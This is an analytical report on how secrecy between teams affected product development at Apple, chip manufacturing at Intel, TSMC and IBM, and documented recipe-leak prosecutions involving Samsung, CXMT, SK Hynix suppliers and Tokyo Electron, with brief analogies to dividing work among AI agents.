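Kocienda did need outside help once, when he was writing autocorrection, which guesses the letters a person meant to type. He wanted to consult the Apple engineers who had built text entry for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. He asked one manager and then Forstall, and eventually got permission to talk to them as long as he did not say why. They described their own work, which helped him understand an unfamiliar subject, but he couldn't ask them to work on his problem. The first iPhone went on sale with a very simple system. If someone pressed five keys, it could suggest only five-letter words.

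When asked how much the other group's experience had mattered, Kocienda said it hadn't. He worried that bringing in more people would have changed a small team in which everybody had a clear responsibility. He may be right, but he is not in a good position to judge what he missed, since he never had the full conversation. The same experts later took over Japanese text entry on the iPhone, which at least suggests that he missed something.

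The difference between these memories and Grignon's has a lot to do with which people Apple separated. Kocienda and Williamson shared a locked floor with most of the people whose work affected theirs. Apple separated the people who made the processor from those who made the radio, even though the two parts had to exchange signals constantly. A company that divides work among AI agents would also have to decide which agents to separate.

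### AirPods and the cost of meeting late

Chris Deaver worked at Apple as a human resources partner from 2015 to 2019, and managers often called him in when teams fell out, usually over a complaint that one team was not sharing with another. In Fast Company's *How Apple overcame its culture of secrecy to create AirPods Pro*, he describes how secrecy affected work on the first AirPods, Apple's wireless earphones. Teams worked apart for months and came together only shortly before the launch, when they met for five or six hours every day. People burned out, and some wanted to leave Apple or never work with a certain colleague again.

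Deaver doesn't say how many people attended or for how long. If 20 people met for five hours a day over 20 working days, the meetings would have taken 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. A product that sells in the millions can easily pay for that. The teams may have lost more in the months before, when each built on its own guesses about what the others were doing. A wrong guess is easy to correct in the first week, but by the last month a lot of finished work depends on it.

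Deaver and a few colleagues looked for groups at Apple that cooperated well and found one among the camera engineers. The camera teams met once a week to share their progress, problems and needs. They called the meeting a *braintrust*, a term from the film studio Pixar. Almost nobody outside the camera group seemed to know much about it, so Apple had overlooked a working solution to its problem. This is another cost of compartmentalization, although large companies with no special secrecy also overlook good ideas in other departments.

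The human resources group helped set up similar meetings for the next model, AirPods Pro. Deaver says that the teams cooperated far better, and that Apple went on to use the method across research and development. The teams still hid the product from the rest of the world, and nobody he spoke to wanted that to change. In effect, Apple let everyone working on the earphones share what each team had previously kept to itself. More people must then have known the whole design, but Deaver doesn't say whether more of it leaked.

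AirPods and AirPods Pro offer the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in these accounts, but it is a weak one. The teams started the second project with everything they had learned on the first, including who was difficult to work with. The first AirPods also sold extremely well, so secrecy did not stop Apple from making a successful product. Deaver has an interest in promoting this lesson, since he now runs a consultancy that advises companies on their culture. His description of the problem is easier to believe than his description of the cure, because he saw the quarrels himself but can only guess how AirPods Pro would have gone without him.

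### Focus, politics and frightened newcomers

Lashinsky's sources saw an advantage in not knowing what other teams were doing. He compares Apple employees to horses in blinders, which charge ahead because they can't see to either side. People who can't interfere in each other's projects have more time for their own. They also have little opportunity for office politics, because the average employee doesn't know enough to take part. Lashinsky was skeptical at first, but so many people told him this that he came to believe it.

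Deaver remembers infighting, personal agendas and people who hoarded important information, which sounds like politics. Both accounts may be accurate, because Lashinsky's claim was about employees below a certain level, and the disputes that reached Deaver may have been between more senior people, who did have information to withhold. Apple had also changed. Deaver thought its habits suited small teams of engineers who had known each other for years, but worked less well as the company grew and spread to more places. Engineers with old friends in many departments can usually learn from them what the rules prevent a newcomer from asking about.

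Secrecy was hardest on new employees. Deaver heard one after another ask how to know whom they could talk to, and when. One didn't want to end up "fired or in jail". He interviewed successful leaders in hardware, retail, design and operations and found that they shared far more than new employees realized was possible. Unlike experienced staff, new employees didn't know which rules were flexible, so they followed a stricter version than anyone had intended.

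Rice's team saw the same confusion among engineers, who asked whether they had broken secrecy by saying something in a park. Some believed that anything not on Apple's website was confidential. Engineers could be fired for saying too much, but nobody would blame them personally if saying too little slowed a project. A sensible person in that position stays quiet whenever the rule is unclear, so employees can end up keeping much more secret than the company intended.

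One crude remedy Lashinsky mentions was to give each Apple recruit an "iBuddy", a colleague outside their own team who could answer questions. Many recruits met theirs once or twice and then became too busy.

### Competing teams

Lashinsky writes that Apple sometimes kept teams apart because they were unknowingly competing with each other, but he gives no example. The best-known possible example is the company's phone projects of the mid-2000s. Merchant counts as many as five, from small research efforts to a partnership with Motorola. MacStories' *A Frontline Perspective on the Birth of the iPhone* summarizes his account, in which the main contest was between a touchscreen phone and one based on the iPod.

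The executives knew about this contest. Merchant describes them debating which of the two projects to pursue, in a passage quoted in OSnews' *The secret origin story of the iPhone*. People below them knew less. Even Tony Fadell, who ran the iPod division, told Vogelstein that he had known about the touchscreen prototype but not in any detail, because it was "a Mac thing". Jobs showed it to him in mid-2005 and asked if they could make a phone out of it. By then Fadell's division had been experimenting with internet-connected iPods for about a year.

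It is less clear that Apple wasted anything. In 2005 Jobs had no idea how long it would take to shrink the Mac's operating system to fit a phone, so an iPod that could make calls was a reasonable backup. The two designs also differed enough that one could succeed where the other failed. Vogelstein says Apple built three entirely different devices in two years, but he presents them mostly as successive attempts by people learning how to make a phone. None of the accounts identifies waste caused by secrecy rather than by trying two ideas, meaning work that one group would have skipped if it had seen what the other was doing.

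Joshua Strickon, one of the earliest engineers on the touchscreen, left Apple in 2004 believing that the company would never use it. He blamed a lack of agreement about what to do with the prototypes. Apple did not yet have a plan to hide from him, so secrecy was not the reason he left.

### Integration from the top

At Apple, it was mainly the executives who fitted the parts together. Jobs divided the iPhone among separate groups for hardware, design and software, according to WTVR's *Trial gives sneak peek into Apple's inner workings* (2012), and then reviewed the results himself. Kocienda told Quartz that Jobs did not manage programmers directly but looked at their work, usually every week. Greg Christie's "shockingly small" interface team presented to Jobs at bi-weekly meetings. Once Jobs approved a design, the team had to win over a board member and then the chief designer, Jony Ive,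 according to AppleInsider's *Apple software engineer details development of original iPhone*.

Managers also sent information upward in writing. Williamson told the Computer History Museum that his manager, Henri Lamiraux, sent out daily and weekly reports on unsolved problems, with graphs of bug counts, and that Forstall compiled the results into briefing books. The managers argued about how much time the reports took, but Williamson thought they had found the right balance.

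Specialists were a second link, because some of them worked on every product. At the trial, the designer Christopher Stringer described a group of 15 or 16 industrial designers who sat around a kitchen table and drew everything Apple made. They could apply what they learned on one device to the next without any other team hearing about it. In the worked example's terms, they were integrators for how all Apple's products looked, which may be why so few people could enter their lab.

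This kind of integration works best for things an executive can judge by sight and touch. Jobs could tell in a few seconds whether a list scrolled smoothly, but not whether two chips would fail to communicate. In early 2006 he and Ive were very proud of a brushed-aluminum prototype, until an antenna expert, Ruben Caballero, and another engineer, Phil Kearney, went to the boardroom to explain that radio waves don't travel well through metal. Vogelstein attributes the mistake to the designers' ignorance of physics, and secrecy may have had nothing to do with it. Still, Jobs and Ive had access to everything and missed a conflict between two parts of the phone because they lacked an antenna engineer's knowledge.

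An orchestrator that receives only finished results or short summaries from other agents could make the same kind of mistake. Giving it all the details might help, but then one agent would have all the information that compartmentalization is meant to keep separate.

A top executive can also review only so many projects. Jobs could see the iPhone every week because it mattered more than almost anything else at Apple, but he could not have done the same for fifty products. A team loses time when it has to wait for a busy executive to settle a question it could have settled with the teams next to it.

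### Secrecy and Apple's AI research

Apple's AI research suffered from a different kind of secrecy: the company had long prevented its scientists from publishing their work or sharing it at conferences. In 2017 The Outline quoted Bloomberg Businessweek's judgment that Apple's reluctance to publish was making its AI work less effective and limiting its hiring. Such a policy puts off researchers who want a public reputation, and the company gets less criticism and fewer ideas from outside. Apple seems to have accepted part of the argument, because it started a machine learning blog that July.

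The criticism is about what Apple told the outside world. It doesn't show that restricting communication between Apple's teams harmed its AI research, since a laboratory can let its researchers discuss everything with each other and still publish nothing. The criticism also predates the chatbots that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was later compared with, so it can't explain how Siri has fared against them. Blaming compartmentalization for Siri's problems would require knowing which teams could not see each other's work and what they would have done differently if they could.

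### How reliable the witnesses are

Forstall spoke under oath, and several reporters heard him, so there is little doubt about the locked floor or the ban on outside hires. The accounts differ slightly on details, such as how many times employees had to show their badges to enter some labs (four according to Vogelstein, five or six according to The Next Web). Forstall also had a reason to emphasize hardship, because Apple was trying to convince a jury that Samsung had copied something difficult and expensive. The arrangements may also have been less unusual than they sound. An analyst told Communications of the ACM that most of what the trial revealed was normal for a company developing new products.

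The books depend on the memories of people who had often quarreled with each other. Farber (2017) reported in Fortune that when an extract from Merchant's book appeared, Schiller said parts of it were false. The disputed story, in which Schiller fought for a physical keyboard on the iPhone, came from former employees including Fadell. Merchant quotes a former Apple executive who advised him "not to believe a single word Tony Fadell says", though Schiller also has a reputation to protect. The dispute is not about secrecy, but it matters here because Fadell is also a source for what the iPod division knew about the touchscreen.

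The published accounts also favor famous products. Journalists write books about the iPhone, and a consultant tells stories about AirPods, because everyone has heard of them. If secrecy between teams ruined a product at Apple, the company probably canceled it before announcing it, and the people who worked on it may still be bound by confidentiality agreements, so the accounts could understate the worst harm secrecy did. They could also exaggerate its everyday harm, because an engineer who worked eighty-hour weeks toward a fixed deadline had several reasons to be miserable, and secrecy makes a better story than long hours or a deadline.

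None of the witnesses measured anything. Dash wrote in 2009 that secrecy obviously cost Apple "many millions of dollars" a year, but he did not calculate the figure and admitted that the cost was hard to estimate. Apple's profits are not good evidence for its defenders either, because good design, close control of hardware and software, and Jobs's judgment could explain them without lockdown rooms. Google told its employees about nearly every upcoming product in the same period, and it also became one of the most successful companies in the world.

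## Chip manufacturing: how process knowledge is divided and what that costs

Apple designs its own processors, but other companies make them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is the largest *foundry*, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. While Apple mostly hides what a product is, TSMC hides the manufacturing methods that its engineers have to use every day.

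### How a factory makes a chip

Chips are made on a *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon. One wafer holds tens to hundreds of chips, according to Intel's *Transforming Manufacturing Yield Analysis with AI*. The factory builds the circuits in layers. For a typical layer, one machine coats the wafer with a film of metal or insulator (*deposition*). Another adds a light-sensitive coating, the resist, and shines light on it through a patterned mask (*lithography*). After the resist is developed, it covers only some of the film, and a third machine removes the uncovered film (*etching*). Then the factory cleans or polishes the wafer and starts on the next layer. The full sequence, or *process flow*, has hundreds of steps, which engineers group by type into *modules*.

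The modules are hard to separate because they affect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a film is 100 nanometers thick and the etching machine removes 2 nanometers a second, so it runs for 50 seconds. The deposition team finds that it gets a more even film at 110 nanometers and makes the change without telling anyone. The etching machine now leaves 10 nanometers of film at the bottom of every hole, and the connections fail. Etching for five more seconds would remove the remaining film, but it would also wear away more of the resist. If the resist has to be thicker to survive, the lithography team will find it harder to print fine lines.

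Some of these effects are very hard to foresee. Intel's engineers found that barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water could change their results. In one case the length of a cooling hose, which nobody would have put on a need-to-know list in advance, had a catastrophic effect.

Small faults also accumulate across steps and lower the *yield*, the share of chips that work. If each of 500 steps ruins one chip in 1,000, the yield is about 61%. If each ruins one in 10,000, it is about 95%. So a rival that already knows the general method can still gain a lot from a chipmaker's exact settings.

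### Who sees what

Each module engineer is responsible for one type of step. They know the settings of their own machines, and they need to know what condition wafers arrive in and what condition the next module requires. They usually don't need to know other modules' settings.

Process integration engineers choose the order of the manufacturing steps and set a target for each one, such as the thickness of a film or the width of a line. When the etching and lithography teams want incompatible things, an integration engineer has to find a compromise. Even these engineers don't need to know every setting. They can ask for a 100-nanometer film without knowing what gas pressure produces it.

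A chipmaker can therefore divide its recipe by module, and can also separate the targets from the settings that achieve them. A thief with only the targets would still have to work out the settings, but a serious rival has its own module engineers and often buys the same machines, which makes this easier.

Yield engineers find out why chips fail by working backward from the test results through the records of every machine that handled the wafer. Suppose chips fail only when one deposition machine has made the film slightly thin and the wafer then goes through one etching chamber. Each module's records look normal on their own, so only somebody who can compare them will find the fault. A yield engineer may not know why the process steps are in their current order, but needs data from all of them.

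Engineers from the equipment makers also work inside the factory, installing and tuning their machines. They often understand a machine better than the customer does, and they learn how the customer uses it. They see only a small part of each customer's manufacturing process, but they see that part at several competing companies.

### What TSMC says about its protection

TSMC relies mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, according to the market research firm TrendForce. In 2013 the company set up a register of its employees' innovations, and in 2024 it added a center to manage them. The Star's *TSMC to market system to manage trade secrets, its lawyer says* (2025) reports that the register connects to the company's personnel and computer systems. Software uses it to monitor projects, track joint development with outside partners and identify talented staff. TSMC has also described a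 system that monitors registered secrets and matches them with one another.

A register like this helps a company prove in court what it owned, but it doesn't limit what an engineer can learn at work. It could weaken compartmentalization by collecting in one database what the company has tried to keep apart. When someone asked TSMC's lawyer whether the database would attract hackers, he answered that encryption would keep them from reading any files they stole. Encryption doesn't protect against a person who has permission to open the files. *TSMC Pioneers a New Era in AI-Powered Trade Secret Management* (Nenni, 2026) describes AI tools that identify, classify and monitor critical information. A tool that classifies all of a company's secrets needs access to all of them, which is more access than most of the company's engineers should have.

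The rest of the published system is mostly administrative. TSMC's *Proprietary Information Protection* describes a division in charge of the policy on secrets and related confidential information, committees from every part of the company that meet monthly, and a yearly competition for the best protection practices. TSMC's *Information Security* names a senior vice president as head of information security, supervised by a board committee.

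TSMC also promises customers the same protection they would have in their own factories, through audits, system design and security controls. A foundry has reason to keep its customers' information separate because many of them compete with each other. Partners that supply technology have the same concern. Chartered Semiconductor, a foundry in Singapore, worked with both Motorola and Lucent on copper wiring and managed the two agreements separately to protect each partner's secrets.

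Nearly all of this information comes from TSMC. The company has the same legal incentive as Bimbo to describe its protections as strict, and it also plans to sell the system to others. The committees and registers don't show outsiders how much of the process an individual engineer can see. TSMC reported a theft in 2025 despite these measures, but one known theft is weak evidence of how many the measures prevented.

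### Intel's Copy Exactly

In the 1980s Intel had the opposite problem, because its factories learned too little from each other. Chao and Splinter, in *Intel Technology Journal Q4, 1998*, describe a predictable drop in performance whenever the company transferred a new technology from development to manufacturing. The drop and recovery formed a U on a graph of yield over time, so employees called it the "Intel U". They also used the word "refsnart", "transfer" spelled backward, according to Chip History's *Craig Barrett*.

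The cause was mostly well-meant engineering, as each factory chose its own equipment and altered the process to improve it or to suit the products it already made. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, concluded that uncontrolled innovation could limit output during a transfer. In one generation of chips, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to become equivalent. In an earlier generation, every factory had learned the same things by itself, duplicating effort even though no one was keeping secrets.

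Intel's answer was *Copy Exactly*, which it developed for a generation of chips in the 1990s. The rule was to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers compared the factories at four levels:

- the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flow and temperature
- the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film
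- small test structures that showed whether a group of steps worked together
- the finished chips

If something did not match, they had to find the cause. They could not adjust another setting to compensate, because that might upset something nobody was measuring.

This required a lot of sharing. Engineers from the development and production lines inspected both lines, and all worked from the same documents. Anyone could propose an improvement, but the sites had to adopt it together, normally within a week. Fong follows a proposed change through this system in *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*.

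Many engineers disliked having a common recipe. In a talk recorded in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel executive recalled that the 21 participants at a meeting asked if they could vote on the idea. He told them they could, but that he had 22 votes. He admitted that the approach "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they want to tune their own factory.

Intel reported that two new factories started with the same yields as the development line. Copying also made faults easier to find. When a subtle defect appeared in the metal wiring, engineers compared the lines and found two possible causes. Within a week they traced the defect to a typing error in a machine's settings. They thought the search would otherwise have taken many weeks. The figures are Intel's own, and the company made other manufacturing improvements in the same period, so Copy Exactly may not deserve all the credit.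 The search for the defect is better evidence because it shows how sharing saved time.

Under Copy Exactly, an etching engineer in one factory mostly shares information with etching engineers in other factories, so a company could use the method and still hide the lithography settings from all of them. But it increases the number of people who know each part of the process. In the worked example with four parts and 25 people on each, the chance of a full leak was 0.24% without integrators. If the firm copies the process to three more sites with the same staffing, 100 people know each part, and the chance rises to about 16%. Intel accepted more exposure of this kind to get better yields.

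### What a view of the whole is worth

Comparisons of development projects support Intel's choice. The management researcher Marco Iansiti studied mainframe makers as they developed multi-chip modules, packages that connect several chips closely. He expected organizations that focused on the whole system to draw on a wider range of expertise to solve problems. AcaWiki's *Technology integration* says he found broad support for his predictions when he measured success by lead time. Successful projects tended to have an integration group whose members looked for conflicts between parts early.

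Iansiti's related paper, *Technology development and integration* (1995), drew on field investigations at all the leading mainframe makers, so its sample is representative, but the industry had only a few such companies. A later study, *How the Incumbent Can Win*, covered projects at all the major chipmakers as they introduced new generations of process technology. It linked success to knowledge from experiments and from individuals' accumulated experience, and found large differences between competitors.

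None of these studies isolated the effect of secrecy. A team can lack a view of the whole because nobody thought to appoint an integrator, and a secretive firm can appoint one with full access. The results suggest that removing integrators would hurt development, which is a narrower claim than that secrecy slows it.

Firms nevertheless seem to integrate less when they fear leaks. Using survey data on American manufacturers, Venturini et al. found that firms connected research less closely with their other departments in industries where more research know-how spilled over to competitors. If system-wide teams are faster, these firms may be giving up speed to protect what they know. The comparison is across industries, though, so differences in technology could account for part of the finding.

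### How copper wiring spread

The wires inside chips were once aluminum. Copper has about 40% less electrical resistance, which makes chips faster, but it contaminates silicon and is very hard to etch. IBM started working on this problem in the 1960s and eventually reversed the usual order of steps. It etched trenches in the insulator, lined them with a barrier that keeps the copper in, filled them with copper, and polished off the excess. Around 1989 its researchers found that electroplating filled the trenches without flaws. This surprised people in the industry, because it meant dipping extremely clean wafers into what they regarded as a dirty solution.

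IBM published the general ideas behind its work but withheld the details, and it rewarded researchers with money and promotions instead of letting them publish sensitive results. In 1995 it signed a secret agreement with Novellus, a small equipment maker, to develop the copper-plating machine. Novellus could not reveal that it worked with IBM, and at first it could not sell the machine to certain companies. IBM located the project in Portland, Oregon, near Intel's development facilities, to mislead competitors.

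IBM shipped its first copper chips in September 1998, and Motorola followed in mid-1999. The Taiwanese foundries TSMC and UMC shipped theirs at the end of 1999, only about 18 months after starting research on copper. Lim (2009) used this case in *The many faces of absorptive capacity* to study how firms acquire technology from outside, and concluded that as a technology matures it becomes "encoded" and firms depend increasingly on combining knowledge from their suppliers.

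TSMC worked closely with Applied Materials, the largest equipment maker, and UMC was an early customer of Novellus. Applied Materials said it had learned mainly by working with customers, including Motorola, AMD, Intel and Fujitsu. An equipment maker can pass on this knowledge without revealing any customer's settings. If its engineers see a part corrode in one factory, they will design the next machine with a better part, and every later buyer will benefit. They can do this even if a confidentiality agreement forbids them to repeat a customer's formula.

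IBM did not entirely object to this. Some of its employees realized that equipment would cost IBM less if the whole industry used copper, because the suppliers could spread their development costs over more machines. IBM also received a royalty from Novellus, though not from the other equipment makers.

Rivals also inferred things that IBM had not told them. Sematech, a research consortium, paid IBM $1 million for samples and electrical measurements. IBM did not say how it deposited the copper, but several researchers guessed from the data that it used electroplating. Motorola, which was designing a processor with IBM, drew conclusions from the *design rules*, the limits that designers must follow so that the factory can make the chip.

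Patent records also suggest that others built on IBM's work. Copper patents cited IBM's patents 162 times and those of Texas Instruments, the next most cited company, 65 times, excluding companies' citations of their own patents. Patent examiners add some citations, so a citation does not prove that the inventor had read the earlier patent.

IBM still benefited from the secrecy. It had a lead of one to two years, sold more than a million copper chips before its competitors sold any, and had the best yields. The first copper chips from TSMC and UMC used copper in only two layers, compared with six in IBM's. IBM also still kept the barrier material and the composition of the plating bath secret. Other companies learned to make copper chips, but apparently not as well as IBM did.

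### Know-how that engineers exchange

Knowledge also moves between companies by routes other than suppliers. Appleyard (1996), in *How does Knowledge Flow*, surveyed 134 employees of chip and equipment companies, 96 of them at American firms and 27 at Japanese ones. They shared knowledge with other firms through both public and private channels, even though the industry was very competitive. The Americans favored private channels, while the Japanese favored public ones. Most channels placed few controls on how recipients could use the information.

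Sharing information improved the respondents' firms' strategic plans, brought their people into professional networks and helped the industry coordinate its standards. An engineer who has a problem with a machine may get the answer sooner from someone at another company than from a colleague who isn't allowed to discuss it. A company that forbids such conversations protects its own information but loses that help. However, the survey is 30 years old, and respondents may not have reported exchanges that their employers would have forbidden.

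Another reason foundries have to share knowledge is that customers can't design a chip without knowing a good deal about the factory. Intel ran into this when it began manufacturing for other companies. It had long designed its own chips with in-house software adapted to its processes, while outside customers used standard commercial tools that worked with other foundries. When Intel relaunched its foundry business in 2021, it promised to support the standard tools. Its earlier attempt had other problems, including serious delays in its manufacturing technology, so there is no good way to tell how much the in-house tools hurt it. A company that makes only its own chips also has little reason to adopt standard tools, whether or not it is secretive.

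### Whether a process recipe can be divided

Like Michelin, a chipmaker can divide a recipe that already works. Most module engineers need only their own settings and a few agreed measurements of the wafers that enter and leave. Copy Exactly makes dividing the recipe easier in one respect, because people who don't change a step don't need to understand how it affects all the others. People who change the flow or trace faults through it still need a wide view. A factory can keep their number small, but it would lose yield without them.

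Development is much harder to divide. Intel warned engineers not to use Copy Exactly while developing a technology, because developers must be free to change things. The agreed measurements that let modules work separately keep changing until the process is nearly finished. The switch to copper wiring shows how far one change can spread. It reversed the order of etching and deposition, required a barrier and a new polishing method, and forced factories to handle wafers differently so that stray copper did not ruin other products. Some companies built new plants for it. IBM could hide the plating formula from most of its staff, but the people who polished the wires would have known they were copper.

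Chip development therefore makes a stronger case for hiding particular settings than for keeping everyone from seeing the whole process. A company that divided the recipe for an AI model would need an equivalent of the yield engineer to find out why a trained model performed badly. If the fault came from a combination of the data and a later training setting, an agent instance that could see only one of them would probably miss it.

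## Leak records: suppliers, assemblers and engineers who saw the whole

Chipmaking has also produced the best-documented leaks of process recipes. South Korea and Taiwan treat their most advanced chip processes as national assets, and their prosecutors take suspected thefts to court, which makes some of the details public. The useful details are who held which part of the secret, who asked for it, how it got out, how someone noticed the leak, and what the recipient could do with it.

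### Samsung and CXMT

Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing a process for 18-nanometer DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It recorded the process's steps, about 600 of them, in a Process Recipe Plan, which specifies what equipment a factory uses, in what order and under what conditions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT*. Samsung had apparently put both the order of the steps and many of the machine settings in this one document, so anyone who could read all of it had an integrator's view of the process, whatever their job title.

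The recipient was ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which started in Hefei, China, in 2016. A former Samsung manager named Jeon testified that the company began without basic laboratory facilities or any plan to do its own research, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026).

The three former Samsung employees at the center of the case, Jeon, Kim and Park, had known very different parts of the secret. Jeon had worked at Samsung for 28 years, estimating the cost of equipment for chip plants, and he told the court he knew nothing about the 18-nanometer process. Kim, a former department head, ran CXMT's first development team and recruited engineers for it. Park, a process architecture engineer, had worked on the 18-nanometer process and had seen the plan.

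In a written statement obtained by Korea JoongAng Daily, Jeon said that David Wang, then CXMT's chief executive, summoned him and other Korean employees between October and December 2016. According to Jeon, Wang told them to bring all of Samsung's recipes and equipment information, and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. Jeon made this claim while asking an appeal court for a shorter sentence, so he had a reason to stress the pressure on him. The meeting also can't explain the main theft, because investigators think Park copied the plan in September, before it took place.

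Park copied the plan by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook, at about 50 steps a page. Diep Anh (2025), in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, reports that Park expected Samsung to notice copied files or photographs, and chose a Samsung-issued notebook to avoid making its security staff suspicious. The notebook then went to Kim. Samsung's controls may have worked as intended, since fear of them seems to have kept the plan from leaving as a file, but they couldn't stop someone who was allowed to read the plan from writing it down.

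Prosecutors used the handwriting in the notes to identify who had done the copying. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?* names Jeon, but the newspaper's later reports attribute the notes to Park.

The theft went undiscovered for about six years. In 2022 investigators were looking into a different leak, of a Korean company's deposition equipment, in which Kim was also involved. On a server they found a PowerPoint file called "reference photos", with photographs of Samsung's plan. After Kim's arrest, Park complained to Jeon, "I told them not to take photos, but they did."

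CXMT had taken other precautions. Its executives called Samsung "Yellow Mountain", and it hired some Koreans in the name of a fertilizer company. Employees were told to send four heart symbols over the messaging service WeChat if the authorities arrested them or stopped them from traveling. The theft came to light because someone broke the thieves' own secrecy rules. As far as the published accounts show, Samsung's security played no part in exposing it.

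### What CXMT could do with the plan

CXMT already had a recipe when Park joined, but Jeon said it was far from complete. After Park's arrival it came together quickly, and the order of the steps barely changed again. According to prosecutors' figures in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026), the plan grew from 536 steps to 615. The report links the growth to the arrival of an unnamed specialist in ion implantation, a step that fires charged atoms into the silicon. The specialist may or may not be Park.

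The plan also gave CXMT confidence. In 2018 it committed 1.5 trillion won to buying all the equipment for its target output at once. Jeon testified that a company could invest like that only if it was certain its recipe would work, and that he was completely sure the recipe was Samsung's. A company developing its own process would normally have to spend money on some failed attempts before it was that certain.

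Even so, CXMT could not make the chip from the plan alone. It had to adjust the data to its own equipment and check that it worked, prosecutors told Yang, who covered the indictments for Reuters. It also needed people who understood the individual steps, and former team leaders responsible for eight key processes are among those now on trial. CXMT reached mass production of this class of memory in 2023, seven years after Park copied the plan. Samsung had taken only five years to develop the process. The comparison suggests that the 12 pages left a lot of work to do, though it doesn't show that the theft saved no time, because CXMT also had to build a company and its factories in those seven years.

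Most of the other defendants say they did not know that anyone had stolen a plan. They argue that CXMT's Korean engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories. If they are right, compartmentalization offers less protection than the notebook suggests, because a rival could reconstruct a process by hiring one person from each compartment. Rønde's model assumes that such hiring is expensive. CXMT reportedly offered engineers at least twice their previous after-tax pay, but a company planning to invest more than a trillion won can afford that.

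At his first trial, Jeon said that engineers could reproduce such a plan from memory, which helped him deny the charges. On appeal, he confessed and said that they could not. A better reason than his later testimony to doubt the pooled-memory account is that CXMT's materials matched Samsung's by 98.2%, according to Diep Anh. People remember the general order of their work more easily than hundreds of exact entries. However, the published accounts don't explain what the percentage measures, and two companies that make similar chips on similar machines would share some steps anyway.

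### The judgments in South Korea

Kim received a seven-year sentence in February 2025. An appeal court reduced it to six years that July, partly because he had cooperated with prosecutors (Financial News, *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced*, 2025). The Supreme Court then ordered a retrial, which ended on April 23, 2026 with a sentence of six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* noted that both sides could still appeal, but Korea JoongAng Daily later described the sentence as final.

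Jeon received a seven-year prison sentence in April 2026. He had earned about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2 million) from CXMT over six years, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). On October 22, 2026, the Seoul High Court cut his sentence to five years. It accepted that he had compiled information about equipment investment without working directly on development, and gave him credit for testifying in another CXMT case. He and the prosecutors had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

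Park is still at large, probably in China, and is the subject of an Interpol notice. The former head of CXMT's second development team is among those on trial. The convictions are fairly strong evidence that CXMT received and used Samsung's process. The account of how Park copied it is less certain, because it comes from investigators and other defendants, and Park has never answered it in court.

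### What suppliers passed on

Several employees of Samsung's suppliers were also accused in Kim's case, which involved equipment designs as well as process data. Prosecutors say that CXMT separately obtained technology from SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean rival in memory chips, through a supplier. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the supplier employed former SK Hynix staff, and CXMT allegedly offered it valuable equipment orders in exchange for details of the process.

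In June 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld an 18-month prison sentence for a vice president named Shin at one of SK Hynix's partner companies. Three colleagues also received prison terms of 12 to 18 months, and the partner company was fined 1 billion won. Asia Business Daily's *Prison Sentence Finalized for Vice President of SK hynix Partner Company* says they had given a Chinese competitor SK Hynix's recipes for cleaning wafers and its method of making high-k metal gates, which reduce leaking current and make memory faster.

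The reports of that judgment don't name the Chinese company. They describe a leak that ended in June 2020, and prosecutors in the CXMT case say CXMT obtained SK Hynix's technology through a subcontractor that month. The two accounts probably describe the same leak, but CXMT's part in it remains an allegation.

The supplier had learned the recipes legitimately, by working with SK Hynix. At the first trial it claimed to own the technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*. The court rejected most of this defense, but need-to-know rules are still hard to apply when a machine maker and its customer develop a cleaning recipe together. The customer can't withhold the recipe from the machine maker, and each can reasonably feel that some of it is theirs.

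The same supplier also had drawings of a cleaning machine from Semes, a Samsung subsidiary, which it had obtained through former Semes employees and used to develop equipment for export to China. The supplier had therefore combined secrets from two competing groups, and neither group could have discovered this by watching its own staff. South Korea's intelligence service alerted prosecutors, who charged 17 people in January 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *17 Associates of Partner Companies Indicted for Illegally Transferring Semiconductor Technology*.

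### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

In Taiwan, an employee of Tokyo Electron, a TSMC supplier and Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, wanted TSMC's secret information for the supplier's own use. Tokyo Electron was trying to sell etching machines for TSMC's 2-nanometer process. A machine has to qualify for mass production at a particular step, so knowing how TSMC's experiments had gone could help a supplier adjust its machine to pass.

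Chen Li-ming worked in a yield engineering unit at TSMC before joining the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) says that from the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025 he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, for confidential information. The engineers opened files on their work laptops and Chen photographed the screens with his phone, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

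A third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database. Between May 2024 and June 2025, he logged in with the accounts and passwords of colleagues who did not know what he was doing, photographed confidential data and sent it to Chen Li-ming. This is the clearest failure of a compartment in these cases. TSMC had decided that he did not need the data, but it restricted access by account, so he could get in by using a colleague's.

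Chen Li-ming's old job probably helped him too. Yield engineers compare data from the whole factory, so he likely knew which files were worth asking for and who could open them. He would have kept that knowledge after he left, even if TSMC cancelled his access.

TSMC found irregularities in an internal investigation and reported the case in July 2025, about two years after the first requests. Investigators later found more TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage, including manufacturing technology for processes below 14 nanometers.

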